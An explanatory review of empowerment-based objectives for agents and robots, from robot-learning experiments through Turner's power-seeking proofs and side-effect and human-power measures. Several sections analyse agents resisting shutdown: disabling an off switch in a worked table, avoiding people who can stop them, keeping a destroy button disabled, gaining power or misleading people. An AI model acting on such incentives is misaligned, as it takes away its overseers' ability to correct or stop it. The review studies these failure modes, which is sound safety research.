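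The researchers added empowerment to the reward as a bonus, multiplied by a weight β. The robot needed 37,438 attempts to learn the task without the bonus, 31,003 with ordinary empowerment and 28,841 with object empowerment, each averaged over ten runs. In a second task, where the robot already held a tool, object empowerment reduced the average from 15,555 attempts to 11,672 with the gripper and from 52,872 to 37,658 with a broom.

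This doesn't test GDE. The bonus rewards empowerment of every kind, including options useless for the task, with no condition on action values. Rasheed and colleagues cite GDE only once, to explain why ordinary empowerment helped less than object empowerment. They suggest that the robot may have struggled to bring the can to the bin because the bin was in a place with low empowerment, which is the kind of conflict GDE was designed for.

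In *Object Empowerment*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, Rasheed (2026) returned to the task of fetching the gripper and compared empowerment with a simpler bonus for visiting rarely seen states. The agent needed an average of 37,200 attempts to learn the task without a bonus, 17,692 with the simpler bonus, 12,559 with ordinary empowerment and 11,494 with object empowerment. The simpler bonus achieved about three quarters of the improvement that object empowerment did. These experiments measure how fast an agent learns a fixed task, but the case for GDE depends on how well an agent copes when its task changes. Rasheed lists transfer to new goals, tools and environments among the thesis's open questions.

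Between these two works, Rasheed, Polani and colleagues moved to MiniHack, a set of game-like grid worlds, in *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, and used object empowerment to choose between several tools. They again added it as a bonus, and warned that an agent with a very large β may ignore the task entirely. This is the same problem as stopping at the tunnel, except that the weight is on empowerment instead of on the task. In their conclusion, five years after GDE appeared, they still named combining object empowerment with goal-directed empowerment as a promising direction for research.

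In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (April 2026) studied agents that affect one another's options. They used an approximation that works with continuous movement, which the grid-world version of GDE can't handle. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums, each controlled by an agent that maximised its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright. If the second agent instead maximised the first one's empowerment, the first could stand up in cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

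The other simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents that tended to align with their neighbours. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, they ended up flying in nearly the same direction, and each lost most of its control over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

None of these agents had a task, so the study doesn't test GDE either. Shah and colleagues leave combining empowerment with task rewards to future work. They suspect that a group with high empowerment is easier to steer towards an outside goal, and propose a controller that would first raise the group's empowerment and then direct the group to the goal. GDE instead weighs empowerment against the goal at every step.

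## What the idea offers for safe agents

Keeping options open can help an agent complete its task when something goes wrong, but it does not make the agent safe for the people around it. A robot might preserve its options by blocking a doorway, keeping a shared tool or avoiding anyone who could switch it off. Goal-directed empowerment (GDE) measures only the agent's own options, and its threshold protects only the agent's performance on the task, so GDE accounts for other people's interests only if the reward includes them.

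Catenacci Volpi and Polani present self-preservation as an advantage. A broken agent has no empowerment, so an agent can use falling empowerment as a warning that it is close to a state it can't recover from. This is useful for a robot that works alone. But a robot's empowerment also falls when somebody reaches for its off switch, which is a problem if people may need to stop it.

### Three quantities in place of three laws

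Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani argued in 2017 that real robots can't follow such laws because words like "harm" are too ambiguous. They proposed three quantities instead, each the capacity of a channel from somebody's actions to somebody's later observations:

- **Robot empowerment** runs from the robot's actions to its own observations. A robot that maximises it tends to preserve itself.
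- **Human empowerment** runs from a person's actions to that person's observations. A robot that maximises it tends to protect the person and stay out of the way.
- **Human-to-robot transfer empowerment** runs from the person's actions to the robot's observations. A robot that maximises it stays where the person can influence it and responds predictably.

Salge and Polani illustrated these ideas with simulations of a person and a robot moving around a room. In one, a laser beam blocked the person's path but could not harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam so the person could pass, although nobody had programmed the robot to do this.

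In another simulation, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it was too close to the person. The robot's empowerment was zero inside that distance and lower than usual just outside it, because the person might step towards the robot. A robot that maximises its own empowerment would therefore keep away from people who can stop it. If it could better predict where the person was going, it could stay closer on the side the person was moving away from.

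Transfer empowerment has the opposite effect. It was highest in a ring just outside the shutdown distance, where the person could decide whether to stop the robot. Salge and Polani point out that the robot's own empowerment starts to drop in the same ring, because the robot loses control over its position to the person.

A designer therefore has to decide how much each quantity counts. Salge and Polani reject a strict ranking with human empowerment first, because the robot could nearly always find some tiny improvement in human empowerment and would ignore the other quantities. They discuss a weighted sum but have no principled way to set the weights. They suspect that human empowerment alone would be enough over a long horizon, since a broken or unresponsive robot can't help anybody later, but they did not test this.

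Catenacci Volpi and Polani also say that the three quantities are not a complete account of ethical behaviour. A robot with a short horizon can avoid blocking somebody's path, but it would count an environmental law as a loss of options, even if the law benefits people in the long run.

### An agent that people can switch off

Catenacci Volpi and Polani did not simulate an off switch, but we can use their formula to predict how a GDE agent would respond to one. Suppose the agent has four options, each with an action value of −5, and each leads without noise to a different state. Its GDE is then 2 bits at any value of µ, the weight on the task. If somebody switches the agent off, its GDE falls to 0 bits, and its value falls to −20 because it keeps losing points until the run ends. It can disable the switch first, but this takes one step and reduces the value of each option to −6.

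| Choice | Average action value | Average GDE (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | −6 | 2 |
| Leave it, with a 10% chance of shutdown | −6.5 | 1.8 |
| Leave it, with a 4% chance of shutdown | −5.6 | 1.92 |

If the chance of shutdown is 10%, disabling the switch is better for both the task and the agent's options, so the agent disables it at every µ. If the chance is 4%, the agent leaves the switch alone when µ is above about 0.14, but only because disabling it takes too long to be worth it. The agent still isn't indifferent to shutdown, and a quicker way to disable the switch would change its decision.

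The result also depends on how the designer scores a shutdown. If shutdown ended the run and stopped the loss of points, its value would be 0, and an agent with a high µ would try to get itself switched off. At a low µ it would still resist. In this example the agent would be indifferent to shutdown at a µ of about 0.28, but that µ would be different in a state with other values or fewer options, so no single µ makes the agent indifferent everywhere.

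Agents that pursue only a task can have the same incentive. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could expect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions and rescaled. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

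Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with certain symmetries, including many where somebody can shut the agent down. The symmetry is that a larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one. For any reward function that makes the smaller set better, swapping the rewards between that set and its copy gives a reward function that makes the larger set better. Most reward functions therefore favour keeping options open. There are exceptions, such as a reward function that rewards the agent only for being off, for which the optimal policy is to shut down.

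A GDE agent with a very large µ follows the optimal policy, so this tendency applies to it across tasks. With a low µ, the agent seeks options because the formula rewards them directly, whatever the task. Lowering µ to make the agent more cautious can therefore make it more resistant to shutdown.

Turner extended the theory to learned policies in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, so results about optimal policies may not apply to them. This caution would matter for a version of GDE that learns, but it doesn't affect the published algorithm, which computes the optimal values exactly.

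### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

An agent can also prepare for future tasks without trying to gain as many options as possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, wanted to stop agents from doing needless damage. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can't later put flowers in the vase. They therefore gave the agent a bonus for being able to do other tasks afterwards:

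bonus(s) = β × average over goals i of γ^Nᵢ(s)

Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from state s to goal i, γ is a discount factor below 1, and β is the weight on future tasks. The formula applies to a world without noise and leaves out a factor for when the agent receives the bonus. Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they can while still letting the agent complete its current task. GDE has no such rule, so its agent can stop short of the goal.

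This bonus alone can make the agent interfere with people. If someone is about to eat food, any future task that involves the food will become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent receives the bonus for a goal only once both could have reached it, so Nᵢ(s) becomes the larger of the two distances.

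With γ = 0.9, an intact vase five steps away from both agents contributes 0.9⁵ = 0.59 before averaging, and the agent loses that contribution if it breaks the vase. The person would have eaten the food if the agent had done nothing, so the food contributes nothing and the agent gains no bonus by taking it.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without noise, an agent with no current task can't earn more of this bonus than it would by following the baseline. In their grid worlds, the agent interfered only when it had no baseline. They leave the choice of baseline to the designer. "Doing nothing" is easy to define in a grid with a "stay" action, but harder to define for a robot in the middle of a vital job, where an abrupt stop could hurt somebody.

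The baseline would also remove part of the incentive to resist shutdown. If the agent would have been switched off even while idle, it could not have done future tasks anyway, so it gains no bonus for them by staying on. It could still resist for the sake of its current task. GDE has no baseline and counts every option the agent can get, including any it takes from other people.

### Preserving the person's options instead

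Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that goal-directed empowerment could serve people if the agent did its task while preserving somebody else's empowerment. They propose this for robots that assist people and for companions in video games.

Their example is a computer-controlled companion that Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had built for a dungeon game. As Salge and Polani describe it, the companion maximised a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and its influence on the player. When two enemies attacked, it saved itself first, because the player could survive a hit, and then rescued the player.

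Each part of the sum affected how the companion behaved. When it acted only on its own empowerment, it would not follow the player into a narrow corridor. It did follow once the sum included its influence on the player. It also avoided the player's line of fire until the researchers made it assume that the player would not kill it.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani say that with GDE such a companion could "in principle" do any other task as well. They did not write out the objective or test it. One way to write it is to let HEₕ(s) be the person's h-step empowerment in state s. The robot would then choose its action A to

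maximise E[HEₕ(S′)] subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄ₛ

where S′ is the state after the robot's action, Q is the value of that action for the robot's task and Q̄ₛ is the required level. With a fixed µ, the robot would take the action with the highest µQ(s, a) + E[HEₕ(S′)].

In GDE, the information and the task value both depend on the agent's own action sequences. Here the information depends on the person's actions and the task value on the robot's, so the change is bigger than replacing one agent with another. The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute human empowerment, but the robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and of its own behaviour over the next h steps.

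Suppose the robot's shortest route goes through a cell next to a person in an open, noiseless grid. Entering that cell reduces the person's one-step options from five cells to four, a loss of 0.32 bits or 0.22 nats. If a detour takes one extra step, the robot takes the detour when µ is below 0.22 and the shortest route otherwise. Here µ sets how much the robot may inconvenience someone to finish its task sooner.

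The new objective also changes how the robot treats its off switch. If the person can see whether the robot is on, a working switch adds to the person's options, and disabling it reduces human empowerment. But a robot that is off can't help, so if its help gives the person more options than the switch does, the robot still has a reason to resist shutdown.

### Helping one person at another's expense

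The modified objective covers only one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how helping one person affects a bystander. In their 5 by 5 grids, a user and a bystander walked to goals that kept moving, while an assistant rearranged boxes. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it, but neither took the bystander into account.

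Yang and colleagues measured empowerment from how people behaved in the simulation, without searching for the best distribution over actions. They counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
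|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the empowerment-maximising assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

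Empowerment was the less harmful objective for the two most capable assistants, the only ones for which the differences between objectives were statistically significant. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander gained little. Harm to bystanders is therefore not specific to empowerment, and giving an assistant a goal to pursue can make it worse.

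Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user collected significantly less reward. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

### Options that nobody wants

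Even with only one person involved, more empowerment may not help that person do anything they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved this with a simple kind of environment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board with seven switches, which are irrelevant to any goal the person might have. A robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

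- **The switches work.** At each step the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing, which gives eight choices. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, so the person's empowerment is 9 bits. The person can't enter any room.
- **The doors work.** The person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay outside. There are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. The person can enter whichever room they want.

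A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore locks the doors and turns on the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole history of states. Counting only the final state, as Catenacci Volpi and Polani do, leads to the same choice, because the switches can end up in 64 settings (6 bits), while working doors allow five final positions (2.32 bits).

The proof covers any number of rooms N, switches m and steps T. Empowerment is T log₂(m + 1) with the switches and log₂(NT + 1) with the doors. It is always higher with the switches if there are at least N + 1 of them, and the gap grows without limit as one adds switches or steps. Real environments also have many details that people can change but don't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of somebody who wants a clean room and doesn't mind where each speck of dust is.

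Catenacci Volpi and Polani built this environment to make empowerment fail, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. They also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no options were useless. Even there, the ranking of states by empowerment only partly matched their ranking by how attainable the goals were. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

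The threshold in GDE doesn't solve this problem, because it applies to the robot's task. Applying it to the person's task would rule out the switches, since no sequence of flips gets the person into a room. But the robot would then have to know what the person wants, and the appeal of human empowerment is that the robot doesn't need to know this.

### Measuring whether people can reach their goals

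Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest considering many possible goals without guessing which one a person has. For each goal g, the robot estimates the probability C(g) that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ over g of C(g)^ζ

where ζ is above 1, so that reliable ways to reach a goal count for more than uncertain ones. In the example with four rooms, and without a discount, working doors give the person log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the switches, every C(g) is zero, so the robot chooses the doors.

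This works only if the designer lists the right goals. If every switch setting were also a possible goal, the person could reach 64 goals with the switches and five with the doors, and the robot would choose the switches again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this measure could exploit the choice of goals.

To cover many people, Heitzig and Potham combine their individual powers as

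P = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξI)

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so that P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P stays below 0 however powerful the other becomes. The robot therefore can't justify taking away one person's last choice by helping the other, which is the protection that Yang's bystanders lacked.

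Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could also use their measure as a constraint on another objective, for example by requiring that people's long-term power never falls below its starting level. They warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Using the measure this way would reverse the priorities of GDE, which puts its threshold on the task.

They derived their robot's likely behaviour in small mathematical models and ran no experiments. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working, because a pause is temporary. It usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It may also disable the pause button if the person depends heavily on its help or is too likely to use either button. So a robot whose only objective is to preserve human power could still stop people from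 getting rid of it.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might mislead people about one another's behaviour if doing so helped those people reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach, including world models that make the robot's actions seem more empowering than they are.
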